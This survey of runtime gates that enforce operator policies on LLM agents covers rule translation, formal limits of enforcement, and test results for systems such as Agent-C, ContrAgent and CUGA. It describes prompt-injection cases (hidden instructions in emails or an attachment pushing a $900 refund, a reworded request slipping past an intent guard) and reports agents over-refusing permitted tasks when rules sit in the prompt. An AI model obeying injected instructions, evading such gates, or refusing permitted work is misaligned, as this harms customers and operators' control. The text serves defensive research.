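Simple checks were enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements. Most often, the program only had to check a call's arguments against a database before running it. For others, it had to reject badly formed calls, ask the user for confirmation through fixed code, or send a fixed text instead of the model's own. Only five requirements, all medical, needed a formal rule about the order of steps or a system that tracks where data goes. In a later experiment, agents completed at least as many tasks with these checks as without them.

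The small number of complex rules does not necessarily mean that Kaptein and colleagues overstate the importance of paths. A rule that requires confirmation also depends on an earlier step, even if checking for it is easy. In addition, the benchmarks cover narrow agents with few tools, where data has few ways to leak.

The 74% depends on the medical policy, which language models wrote because MedAgentBench had none. Without it, 59 of 69 requirements (86%) are enforceable. But ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements needed expert knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The percentages also count every requirement equally, although a rule against canceling a flight that has already flown matters more than one about the format of a reply.

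The remaining 26%, or 33 requirements, mostly concern what the agent says or how it interprets a request. Hong and colleagues found four common themes:

- Tone and role, such as a medical assistant that must stay neutral.
- Invented information, such as the airline's ban on telling customers anything that didn't come from the customer or a tool.
- Procedures, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
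- Common sense, as in "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it," where someone must decide what counts as asking.

An operator can sometimes replace such a requirement with one that a program can check. For the last example, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but then a customer who writes "I'd like something for my trouble" would get nothing. For procedures, the operator can redesign the system to split the job into stages, each with its own agent. Otherwise, the operator must have a person or a second model judge these cases, or accept that the agent will sometimes get them wrong.

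### Letting a model write the rules

*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) points out that existing software for enforcing formal rules is useful only after experts have translated the policy into logic. Language models can now do much of this work cheaply. In *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules through the operating system, an agent running on GPT-5.5 translated 607 policies into rules. All of them compiled, though two needed a retry. Each rule cost about $0.028, whereas a programmer would have cost roughly $11 per rule.

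A rule that compiles may still be wrong. Yu and colleagues had a small open model, gemma-4-26B, extract rules from two of τ²-bench's policies and then checked them with ordinary code. The code repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for a shop (13%), because they could not have worked as written. The model turned the requirement to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past that point. Other rules required the customer's confirmation before the agent could even look something up.

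These checks compare each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, so they can't detect a rule whose meaning is wrong. In a telecom policy, the model wrongly turned "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying old runs of an agent that had no gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded. An operator can do the same with its own logs before turning a rule on, without new tests or model calls.

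Replaying old runs to look for wrongful refusals can't reveal a missing rule. The shop's policy limits refunds to the original payment method or a gift card, but the model produced no rule for this, so the gate let the agent send a refund to another card. Yu and colleagues found the gap only because they compared the gate's decisions with separate checks.

Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the text has at least one rule and that every rule has a requirement that justifies it. If either check fails, the translation may be wrong or the text may be ambiguous.

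### What no gate can enforce

Some policies require an action rather than forbid one. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of a car assistant that must close any window open by more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. With windows open by 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the system determines that the assistant must close the first two. A gate could enforce this by blocking the air conditioning from being turned on until both windows are closed, which turns the requirement into a limit on an action the gate controls.

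This does not work for every required action. Ray shows that a gate that decides before irreversible actions can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. Here "safety" has a technical meaning. As in *Hyperproperties*, let P be the set of permitted runs, some of which may go on forever. P is a safety property if every run x outside P breaks the rule at some identifiable step:

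x ∉ P ⇒ for some n, no continuation of x₁x₂…xₙ is in P

The rule against unapproved refunds above $100 is a safety property because the violation happens when the agent sends the money, and no later step can undo it.

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" can't be enforced, because there is no step at which an agent breaks it. An agent that never confirms a payment does break the rule, but after ten other steps, or a thousand, it could still confirm the payment at the next one.

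Ray requires that a gate never let an action take effect that breaks the rule, whatever the agent proposes, and that it let all proposals through unchanged if they already follow the rule. Suppose the agent proposes a payment. If the gate blocks it, the agent may have been about to confirm it, in which case the gate has interfered with an agent that was following the rule. If the gate allows it, the agent may never confirm it, and the rule is broken because the gate can't reverse the payment. The gate can't distinguish these cases when it has to decide, because the agent's behavior up to that point is the same in both.

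The proof of Ray's Theorem 1 generalizes this argument. If a rule is not a safety property, some run breaks it even though, after every step, the run could still have been completed in a way that follows the rule. At each step, the gate has the same history as in some run that follows the rule, so it must allow the next action, and it ends up allowing the whole violating run. For a safety property, the gate can track the run and refuse exactly those actions that would break the rule. The theorem also requires that the gate's program be able to recognize these actions. It assumes correct answers to any questions about meaning, so it gives no guarantee when a fallible model supplies them.

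The result extends work from 2000 in which Schneider showed that a monitor watching a running program can enforce only safety properties. Ray applies this limit to gates that can't undo an action and must handle unlimited data, such as any payment amount or recipient. Letting the gate replace an action instead of blocking it does not help, because a different action would interfere with a compliant agent, and an equivalent payment would be just as irreversible.

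In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described a more powerful mechanism, the edit automaton, which can hold back actions and release them later. It could enforce the payment rule by holding each payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then releasing both. This works only if the payment can wait. If the confirmation is a receipt that the bank issues only after payment, the automaton would wait forever.

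An operator can often get most of what it wants by choosing a stricter rule. "No new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed" is a safety property, because the second payment would itself be the violation. A gate can block that payment, which leaves at most one payment unconfirmed, but it can't make the agent confirm the first one.

The same limit applies to the agent's work as a whole. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" has the same form as the payment rule, so no gate can enforce it. A gate can stop the agent from paying a wrong refund, but paying the right one still depends on the agent.

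### Checking a set of rules in advance

A rule that can never be broken is useless and probably contains a mistake, so an operator may want to check for such rules before deployment. Ray proves that no program can do this for every possible set of rules. It is already impossible if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, because two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. One could therefore write a rule that is broken exactly when a given program stops, and no general method can determine whether a program will stop.

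Simpler rules avoid this problem. Ray describes a class of rules in which counters only go up, the gate compares each counter only with fixed numbers, and each customer has a separate counter. The class includes spending caps, daily quotas, authentication before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. These rules can be checked for two reasons. Once a customer's total exceeds a $100 cap, the exact amount no longer matters, so in whole dollars the checker needs only the values from 0 to 100 and "more than 100". Customers also don't affect each other's totals, so the checker only has to examine one customer. The check needs a manageable amount of memory, but it may take a long time for a large set of rules.

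Palumbo and colleagues note that a Datalog program always returns a decision on a particular action, but that advance checks for contradictions or redundant rules may be incomplete when rules refer to themselves. *NOMOS* restricts rules to a fixed list of conditions, which makes its checks fast, but they can still miss conflicts where two rules each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

A gate can still apply a rule like this while the agent runs. Suppose the shop wants a customer's refund total to go back down when the goods arrive at the warehouse. The gate can easily add and subtract, but the rule now falls outside the class that Ray shows can be fully checked in advance. The shop would have to test it on recorded runs, which can reveal only the problems that occur in them.

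## Building a gate that checks every action

A gate checks each action an agent proposes against the operator's rules. The simplest gates are short functions that run before each tool call. More elaborate ones keep a record of earlier steps, or require the agent to prove that an action is safe before running it. In published tests, agents with these gates broke few or none of the rules that the gates checked. The agents usually completed at least as many tasks as they did without a gate, though several of the gains could be due to chance.

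### One refund from proposal to payment

Suppose the customer with the cracked coffee grinder wants her $140 back, and the shop requires a supervisor's approval for any refund above $100. The agent proposes the refund without approval, gets a refusal, asks a supervisor, and tries again.

| Step | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | The call goes to the gate, because only the gate has the payment system's password | The same |
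| Parsing | The gate reads the tool (refund), the order number and the amount ($140) | The same |
| State lookup | It finds the order but no approval | It finds a supervisor's approval of $140 for this order |
| Rule evaluation | $140 is above $100 and nobody has approved it, so the refund would break the rule | The approval matches the order and the amount, so the refund follows the rule |
| Decision | Block | Allow |
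| Log entry | The proposal, the facts found, the rule and the refusal | The proposal, the facts found, the decision and the payment system's reply |
| Message to the agent | "Refund rejected: request a supervisor's approval first" | The payment system's confirmation |

Parsing catches malformed calls, such as one whose amount is the text "all of it", before any rule applies. For the state lookup, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the tools' developers supply functions with read-only access to the stored data. The paper's gate, Agent-C, records the tool, its arguments, the facts the gate looked up just before the call, and the result, so that later checks can use them.

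The gate must not count a blocked proposal as a completed action. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a gate called ContrAgent that removes a blocked call from the history it checks. If the call stayed in the history, a blocked refund of $140 could use up the customer's daily limit, and the gate would then refuse a permitted refund of $60. The operator should still log blocked proposals separately, because one threat to agent systems that *Agentao* lists is that nobody can determine which call or decision caused a failure.

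ContrAgent's message to the agent identifies the rule, briefly explains the refusal and, where possible, names the next step, for example "call check_policy first".

### Conditions for a guarantee

This procedure guarantees that the agent follows a rule only if every action passes through the gate, including replies as well as tool calls. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that hid instructions in emails, calendar entries or search results. Of the attacks their gate missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it put the attacker's text in its answer. A shop that wants to control what its agent tells customers must therefore send replies through a gate too.

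The gate must also run where the agent can't change it. An agent that can edit the rule file or the approval log can approve its own refunds. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes running the agent inside a sandbox called the Airlock, whose tools are the agent's only connection to the outside. Before the agent starts, both parties to a deal verify which software the Airlock is running. The Airlock also holds sensitive items, so an agent can ask it to send a passport to a consulate, for example, without ever receiving the file.

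The gate's information must still be correct when the action takes effect. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. But a clerk might refund the grinder by phone just after the gate has checked the order, and the customer would be paid twice. If the gate and the refund tool share a database, engineers can prevent this by locking the order until the payment is complete. For outside systems, Ciliberto and colleagues require a description of what else might change during a call, such as a price that can move by at most a given amount per minute. The action must stay within the limits under every change described.

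Finally, the gate must refuse an action if any error occurs during the check. Agent-C uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. It releases a call only if the solver confirms that the call is permitted, so it refuses the call if the solver runs out of time. The drawback is that an outage can stop legitimate work, such as all refunds while the order database is down.

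Even when all four conditions hold, the gate guarantees only the rules as someone wrote them.

### What the main designs can express

Gates differ in what their rules can refer to and in what the operator has to supply or trust. The table includes the designs already introduced, along with AgentSpec and Progent, two earlier rule languages for agents, and CUGA, an agent from IBM. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes CUGA's policy system.

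| Design | What its rules can express | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Argument checks | Conditions on one call, including comparisons with a database | A developer who writes a check for each tool |
| AgentSpec | An event that triggers the rule, a condition, and a response | The facts available while the agent runs |
| Progent | What the agent has the privilege to do | Someone who can say which privileges a task needs |
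| Agent-C | The order of calls, their arguments and results, and the tools' stored data | Data that no other process changes |
| ContrAgent | The order and number of calls, amounts, permissions, and required follow-up actions | Tests that give a definite yes or no for each event |
| CUGA | Forbidden requests, instructions for a task or tool, human approval, and the format of answers | Mostly triggers that match the wording or meaning of a request |
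| Proof-Carrying Contracts | Any limit that the parties can state precisely | Correct descriptions of the tools, and an agent that can find proofs |

Argument checks use the fewest resources, but a tool may not receive the facts they need. In the airline benchmark, the cancellation tool takes only a ticket number. Hong and colleagues added the customer's ID as an argument so that the gate could compare it with the ticket owner's ID. They had to add arguments like this to six of 16 airline tools and six of eight medical ones. But the agent supplies the customer's ID, so it might copy the owner's ID from the ticket record instead of using the ID of the person it is talking to. Taking the ID from the customer's login would avoid that risk.

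AgentSpec can combine several conditions in a rule, but Kamath and colleagues point out that its rules can't refer to data stored by tools. This makes it hard to require that a refund go to the original payment method if that method never came up in the conversation. Progent focuses on privileges, and Xiao and colleagues group it with systems that track data and privileges to stop attackers from redirecting an agent or extracting data.

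CUGA has five types of policy, two of which can stop an action. An Intent Guard blocks forbidden requests before the agent starts, and Tool Approval pauses the agent until a person agrees. Of the other three, a Playbook adds instructions to the prompt, a Tool Guide adds them to a tool's description, and an Output Formatter changes the final answer.

In IBM's demonstration, a check on the agent's code catches a harmful action that a check on the user's request misses. An Intent Guard blocks the request "delete every contact in CRM", but a reworded version gets past it, and the agent writes code to delete a database. Tool Approval scans that code for sensitive tools and pauses the agent before the code runs. An attacker can reword a request in many ways, but the harmful action still has to use a tool. Scanning may miss a tool call that the code constructs indirectly, so a check inside the tool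 would be safer.

Proof-Carrying Contracts put most of the work on the agent. The parties define a condition C that must always hold, and the agent submits a proof with each call. If i stands for the call's arguments, s for the current state and s′ for a state that could arise during the call, the agent must prove that

for all s and s′: D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

D is the tool's description of what can happen, and s ranges over every permitted state that fits what the agent can see. The agent must also prove that D covers this call. Otherwise, a call for which D allows no resulting state would satisfy the formula automatically.

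Ciliberto and colleagues use the example of a travel agent with a budget of €2,000 that may book only hotels rated 7 or higher. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agent's provider a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the proof fails. The agent then requests a rating through the agreed procedure and gets a 5, which is too low. When the agent asks again, it gets the same 5, because the Airlock has recorded the first answer. The Airlock blocks this hotel without having to detect the agent's conflict of interest. A €900 booking at a hotel rated 8 passes because it meets both the rating and budget requirements.

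An ordinary gate has to determine whether a call is safe, so its rules must be simple enough to evaluate quickly. The Airlock only has to check the agent's proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. But it blocks safe actions that the agent can't prove safe, so an agent that is bad at proofs would lose capability. Ciliberto and colleagues list theorems, reusable components and code among their contributions, but no test of how many tasks agents complete with the Airlock.

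### A rule about order in Agent-C

τ-bench's retail policy requires the agent to identify a customer before doing anything else. In one task, a customer called Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and gives her order number. When Kamath and colleagues used DynaGuard, a model that judges actions against a written policy, the agent opened the order immediately and told the unidentified customer what was in it.

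Agent-C's rule for opening an order can be written, slightly simplified, as

∀t: open(t, o) ⇒ ∃t′ < t: lookup(t′) = owner(o)

If the agent opens order o at step t, it must have found the order's owner by looking up a customer by email at some earlier step t′. Agent-C combines this rule with the record of the run and the proposed call, and uses the solver to check whether all three can be true together.

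1. The agent proposes to open Sofia's order. The record contains no earlier lookup, and nothing the agent does later can put one before this call. The conditions contradict each other, so Agent-C discards the call.
2. The model tries again and proposes to look up Sofia's email address. This rule does not restrict lookups, so the call runs and its result goes into the record.
3. The agent proposes to open the order again. Agent-C reads the owner's ID from the database, finds that it matches the lookup, and allows the call.

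If Sofia had given someone else's order number, the IDs would not match and Agent-C would discard the call in step 3.

The guarantee follows by induction. An empty record breaks no rule of this kind, and Agent-C adds a call to a compliant record only when the solver confirms that the longer record can still comply. So no sequence of proposals can make the agent open an order before the required lookup.

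Because the agent hasn't finished, the solver checks whether the run can still continue in a way that follows the rules. This works well for rules about what must come first. But no single step breaks a rule that something must happen eventually, such as closing every opened file or confirming every payment. Agent-C can only check such a rule when the agent tries to finish, and if a file is still open, the run ends with an error.

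ContrAgent has the same difficulty with open-ended duties, but it can also require the follow-up to be the agent's next action and reject anything else the agent proposes. It tracks rules by updating a formula after each event instead of calling a solver. This is fast, but Xiao and colleagues note that it may detect some violations only after the step that made them unavoidable.

A formal rule can also fail to match its policy. The retail policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and zip code, but the example rule from Kamath and colleagues accepts only an email lookup. If the shop used that rule alone, the gate would turn away customers who correctly gave their name and zip code. Their refund rule is too loose. The policy allows refunds to an existing gift card, but the rule checks only whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card". A refund might therefore go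 to a card that isn't in the customer's account, unless the refund tool makes its own check.

### Effects on rule-keeping and task completion

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and on 34 tasks of their own in which a customer tries to get something forbidden. With three open-weight Qwen3 models, an average of 37.8% of runs followed the rules without a gate, compared with 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Even on ordinary retail tasks, only 23% to 38% of runs without a gate followed the rules, depending on the model.

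The 100% follows from Agent-C's design, since the gate lets through only calls that fit its formal rules. The figure for AgentSpec is less certain because Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into AgentSpec's language themselves, and some of the gap may come from their translation.

The design alone did not determine how the gate affected completed work. Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules. That is the measure of useful capability used here for governance layers.

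| Model and ordinary tasks | No gate | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% | not tested | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | not tested | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0% | not tested | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | not tested | 42.8% |

Qwen3-32B, the open-weight model, gained far more than the two commercial models, which already followed the rules in 70% to 93% of ordinary runs. Some of the smaller gains are uncertain. GPT-5 improved by 2.6 points on retail tasks, but its score without a gate had a margin of 1.9 points over three trials. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec than with Agent-C, even though AgentSpec allowed more violations. Agent-C also raised Qwen3-32B's average time per ordinary task from 333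 to 480 seconds.

ContrAgent kept task completion almost unchanged when it was tested against putting the rules in the prompt. Xiao and colleagues used SOPBench, which covers seven kinds of customer service and includes both permitted and forbidden requests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents that had no rules completed 91% of permitted tasks but handled only 32% of forbidden ones correctly. With the rules in the prompt, agents completed only 64% of permitted tasks because they refused too often, but handled 94% of forbidden ones correctly. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90% and 98%.

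ContrAgent's advantage over prompting grew with the number of rules. On tasks with ten or more rules, agents with the rules in the prompt completed 18% of permitted tasks, while agents with ContrAgent completed at least 77%. The gate added a median of 0.135 seconds to tasks that normally took about two seconds. Xiao and Liu work at Sponsio Labs, which develops the software that ContrAgent came from, so an independent replication would be useful.

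CUGA's policies produced larger gains, but mostly by giving advice. On two sets of office tasks, one of 27 and one of 26, they raised the completion rate by 15 to 37.7 percentage points, depending on the model. In a more detailed test on the 26 tasks, all five policies were Playbooks or Tool Guides, which can't block anything. One told the agent to divide a total by the number of job openings when a user asked for an average. Shlomov and colleagues list which failures each policy fixed in these same tasks, so the gains would probably be smaller on new tasks. The policies also increased token use, from 2.7 million to 8.8 million tokens for GPT-4.1 on the 26 tasks.

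Hong and colleagues measured the effect of simple checks more directly. They ran the same agents with and without a gate on airline, car-assistant and medical tasks, always with the full policy in the prompt. In the runs without a gate, the checks recorded violations but didn't stop them. Depending on the model and tasks, 20% to 78% of these runs broke at least one rule that a program could have enforced. The highest figure came from medical tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent.

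| Ordinary tasks and model | Runs with violations, no gate | Completed, no gate | Completed, with gate | Was the gain significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | No (p = 0.18) |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | No (p = 1.00) |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Medical with eight specific tools, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
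| Medical with two generic tools, GPT-5 | 39% | 64% | 67% | No (p = 0.27) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the gate had no effect. The test uses only tasks whose result changed when the gate was present. GPT-4o solved six more of the 50 airline tasks with the gate than without it, and GPT-5 solved one more. Samples this small can't rule out a loss in capability. The test could easily have missed a drop of a few points for GPT-5, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may detect only large effects. Still, the completion rate did not fall in any of the five comparisons.

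The absence of violations with the gate was expected, because the same checks blocked actions and counted violations. The car benchmark's policy score is a more independent measure because it relies partly on a judging model and covers the whole task. It rose from 0.83 to 0.97, which suggests that the checks enforced much of what the benchmark's designers intended their policy to cover.

### Whether refusals help agents correct themselves

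Hong and colleagues suggest that gates improve completion because the agent learns from a refusal what went wrong and can try something else. They base this on their reading of run records, and the airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues is consistent with it. Neither team compared a gate that explains its refusals with one that blocks the same actions silently.

Other differences could explain some of the gains. On the medical tasks, the gate required extra arguments for most tools, which may have prompted the agent to collect information it would otherwise have skipped. This can't explain the gain in the car assistant, whose tools needed no extra arguments. But some of Hong and colleagues' checks use fixed code to request the user's confirmation, so the software correctly performs a step that the agent might have got wrong, and the agent has nothing to correct.

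Agent-C also seems to help while giving the model little explanation. It discards a forbidden call and has the model generate another, adding an error message only when it runs out of retries. Its large gains with Qwen3 models suggest that a second attempt can be enough in many cases.

Agents don't always try again when a refusal comes with an explanation. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, ContrAgent lowered completion from 90% to 83%. Xiao and colleagues traced the loss to agents that could have retried after a refusal but didn't.

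A refusal also has to be correct. Kamath and colleagues had DynaGuard report errors to the agent in the same way as the other gates, but Qwen3-32B completed only 9.6% of retail tasks with it, compared with 25.5% without any gate. DynaGuard relies on a model's judgment, so it may have refused permitted actions. On airline tasks, however, two smaller Qwen3 models did better with DynaGuard than without it.

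The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Hong and colleagues suggest, that an accurate refusal can help an agent that will try again and has a permitted way to finish. An operator can test how much the explanation contributes by running the same tasks with full messages and with only "call refused".

### From narrow jobs to general-purpose agents

Most of these results come from agents with a short list of tools and a written policy. General-purpose agents usually have neither. Hong and colleagues reviewed 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents and found none with checkable rules for the agent as a whole.

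The medical experiment suggests that more general tools let an agent complete more tasks but also lead it to break more rules. In one version, the agent had two generic tools and wrote its own requests to the records system. In the other, it had eight tools, each for a specific kind of request. Without any gate, GPT-5 broke rules in 39% of runs with the generic tools and in 23% with the specific ones. It completed 64% of tasks with the generic tools and 59% with the specific ones. Hong and colleagues put a gate only on the specific tools, so they did not test whether a gate could control the generic tools equally well.

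A gate for a general-purpose agent also needs information about what the user wants. Xiao and colleagues tested attacks on agents handling tasks such as email and calendars, which are closer to general-purpose work. The gate, ContrAgent, blocked an action if its target came from a tool's output and was not legitimate for the task. This reduced the attack success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%, and wrongly blocked only 0.8% of useful work. But the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own solutions, and a person who asks an assistant to "sort out the trip" doesn't supply a list of people to email.

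Proof-Carrying Contracts might suit open-ended work better, because the parties can set a budget without predicting how the agent will spend it. The contracts still need an accurate description of every tool. Writing one is feasible for a booking tool, but a command line can run almost any program, and someone would have to describe what each program might do.

For now, gates on general-purpose agents are better suited to broad limits than to detailed business rules. *Agentao*, designed for agents that edit files and run commands on a user's computer, uses permission modes, file and network boundaries, and requests for the user's consent. Such a gate can stop an agent from changing files outside a project folder, but it can't distinguish useful edits from harmful ones inside the folder unless someone writes a rule for that too.

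## Choosing how strictly to block or repair actions

A gate should stop agents from breaking rules without blocking useful work. Control theory offers a precise compromise, the maximally permissive gate, which refuses only what it must to enforce the rules. This isn't always the best choice for an agent, because each refusal sends the agent back to its model for another attempt. A gate can also repair a forbidden action instead of refusing it, but then the agent's program does something the agent didn't propose.

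### The maximally permissive gate

The idea comes from supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham set out in 1987 for systems that move from state to state through separate events. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply it to agents. They first separate the events a gate can refuse, such as the agent's tool calls and messages, from those it can't, such as tool results, human decisions and incidents. The designer then works out which states are safe to enter:

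1. List every state the system can reach, and remove those that break a rule.
2. Remove any state from which an event that the gate can't refuse leads to a removed state. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. Remove any state from which the run can no longer finish, then go back to step 2, until neither step removes anything. Finishing includes stopping without acting and handing the task to a person.

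The gate allows every action that leads to a remaining state. Without step 3, the procedure would accept a gate that refused every action. If the procedure removes the starting state, no gate can both enforce the rules and let runs finish.

Suppose the shop's agent puts large refunds in a queue, and the bank can pay them at any time. Each payment must use up one supervisor approval. The gate can keep a refund out of the queue, but it can't stop the bank from paying one that is already there.

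| Unused approvals | Queued refunds | What the bank might do next | Safe to enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Nothing | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Pay the refund and use up the approval | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Pay a refund that nobody approved | No |
| 1 | 2 | Pay one refund and leave the other without an approval | No |

The gate lets the agent queue a refund only when there are more unused approvals than queued refunds. Otherwise, a queued refund could be left without an approval, and paying it would break the rule. For example, two queued refunds with one approval are unsafe because the first payment would use the only approval.

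This works because an approval is a permit that the payment uses up. Gu and Zhu model such permits with a Petri net, a diagram in which actions consume and produce marks. An approval adds a mark and the approved action removes it, so

unused approvals = approvals at the start + approvals granted − approvals used ≥ 0

If the shop's database stored only "approved: yes", the agent could use one approval for two payments. The approval record can also include the order number and the amount, which ties it to one refund.

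No other gate that enforces the rules and lets runs finish can allow more than this one. Under any such gate, the states the system can reach contain no violations, no event outside the gate's control leads out of them, and a run can finish from each. The three steps keep the largest set of states with these properties, which includes every state the system can reach under the other gate.

Simpler rules are often stricter than they need to be. In the travel example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a limit of €600 per night would keep three hotel nights within the €2,000 budget. But it would also rule out one night at €900 followed by two at €500, which total €1,900. A gate that tracks total spending can allow those three nights.

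Better data can let a gate safely allow more actions without any change to its rules. For example, a gate without access to a customer's refund history must refuse a refund in case the customer has already had one. Ciliberto and colleagues also show that for some contracts no program can identify every safe action, so any gate that decides by itself must refuse some safe actions.

### A deployment that no gate could make safe

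Gu and Zhu tried the procedure on a model of an agent that releases software. The agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, gets a person's approval and starts the rollout. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and nothing may go live during a freeze.

In one version of the model, the infrastructure automatically completes any rollout the agent starts. An incident could occur before the rollout finishes, so every state with a rollout under way is unsafe. Any gate that enforces the rule must therefore refuse every deployment.

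Gu and Zhu fixed the problem by splitting the rollout into two phases, with a separate "publish" action at the end that the gate can block. If a freeze begins during the rollout, the gate holds the release until the freeze ends. The new model has 32 reachable states, and the procedure removes only the two that break the rule. If a gate blocks nearly everything, the operator should therefore check whether some action needs a later point where the gate can still stop it.

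### When a stricter gate costs less

In the original theory, a refused event doesn't happen. When a gate refuses an agent's action, the agent receives an error and can request another action from its model, which takes time and money. Gu and Zhu measure how much a gate hinders an agent by counting refusals or model calls until the run ends. By this measure, a maximally permissive gate can hinder an agent more than a stricter one does, by an arbitrarily large factor.

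Their proof uses a small abstract example that also fits the refund desk. The agent can settle a case directly or open the customer's attachment first. Opening it breaks no rule, so the maximally permissive gate allows it. But the attachment contains hidden instructions to refund $900, which the gate always blocks.

Let a be the probability that the agent first proposes to open the attachment. Let b be the probability that, once the attachment is open, the agent proposes the $900 refund instead of settling the case properly. The expected number of model calls is

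maximally permissive gate: 1 + a/(1 − b)

gate that also refuses the attachment: 1/(1 − a)

With the permissive gate, the first call always goes through. In a fraction a of runs, the agent then needs 1/(1 − b) further calls on average before it proposes a proper settlement. With the stricter gate, the agent only has to retry until it proposes to settle the case directly.

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.9, the permissive gate leads to six calls on average and the stricter gate to two. If b rises to 0.99, the permissive gate averages 51 calls and the stricter gate still averages two. The stricter gate needs fewer calls whenever b is greater than a, and the ratio of permissive to stricter calls grows without limit as b approaches 1.

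If the number of calls is limited, this waste can cause tasks to fail. Suppose the operator ends every run after ten calls, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.9. About 19% of runs (0.5 × 0.9⁹) would fail under the permissive gate, compared with about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰) under the stricter one.

The example assumes that the agent settles the case equally well without the attachment. A real attachment might contain the photo of the cracked lid, and an agent that never sees it might deny a valid refund. The method can add a penalty for a bad ending, but the operator has to choose its size.

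Gu and Zhu also derive a general rule for the least obstructive gate. Let J(s) be the expected cost of finishing from state s under the best gate, and let c be the cost of an allowed call, on a scale where a refused call costs 1. If an action leads from s to s′, the gate refuses it when

c + J(s′) > 1 + J(s)

The gate therefore refuses a safe action if allowing it would be worse than making the agent try again. In the attachment example, with c = 1 and b = 0.9, finishing takes ten calls once the attachment is open but only two from the start, so the gate doesn't let the agent open it.

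The rule removes only actions that the maximally permissive gate would have allowed, so bad estimates of the agent's behavior can't cause a violation. But bad estimates can waste a lot of calls. If a is really 0.99 and b is 0.01, but the operator estimates them as 0.5 and 0.99, the rule selects the stricter gate, and the agent needs 100 calls on average instead of two.

### Why the threshold is 43/60

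The same trade-off can determine the order of steps. In the release example, the agent may run the tests and the scan in either order, but both must finish before a person reviews the patch. Suppose hidden text can make the agent request deployment after the tests but before the scan. The gate refuses because nobody has approved the release, and the agent may ask again. Let h be the probability that the agent makes this request instead of proposing the scan.

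At other points, Gu and Zhu assume that 15% of proposals are unusable and the rest are split evenly among the available actions. At the start, the agent therefore proposes the tests and the scan 42.5% of the time each. A gate that refuses the tests until the scan is done keeps the agent from reaching the point where it makes premature requests, but it causes more refusals at the start.

When the gate allows both checks, the agent needs 1/0.85 calls on average (about 1.2) to start one. If the gate allows only the scan, the agent needs 1/0.425 calls (about 2.4) to start it, so the stricter gate adds about 1.2 calls.

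Under the permissive gate, half the runs would begin with the tests. These runs need 1/(1 − h) calls to get from the tests to the scan, whereas getting from the scan to the tests takes 1/0.85 = 20/17. Running the scan first therefore saves, on average over all runs,

½ × (1/(1 − h) − 20/17)

The saving equals the added cost when 1/(1 − h) = 60/17, which gives h = 43/60, or about 72%. The gate should require the scan first above that probability and allow any order otherwise.

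At h = 0.9, premature requests add about 4.4 refusals per run when the order of the checks isn't fixed, and about 1.2 when the scan must come first. At h = 0.98, they add about 24.4 and 1.2, respectively. Fixing the order doesn't help if the agent is equally likely to make premature requests after either check.

In this model, the stricter gate also makes runs more alike. Half of them begin with the tests under the permissive gate, while all of them begin with the scan under the stricter one. The agent loses no useful work, because it has to complete both checks anyway.

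### What the result assumes

The safety guarantee holds only if the model matches the real system. The model must start in the right state, its forbidden states must cover everything the operator considers unsafe, and every tool call must map to the right action in the model. Gu and Zhu consider the software that does this mapping the most likely place for errors. If it records the deletion of a production database as the deletion of a test copy, the gate may allow the deletion.

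The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the gate and reports of outside events reach the gate before it allows the next action. A sandbox can't ensure that the incident team reports a freeze on time. The guarantee also doesn't cover the content of permitted actions, so a permitted patch could still contain a backdoor.

The results about lost capability depend on stronger assumptions. The agent must have some chance of proposing each permitted action, and after a refusal it must choose again with the same probabilities. The gate must also not reveal which actions it would allow, because the agent could then choose among them.

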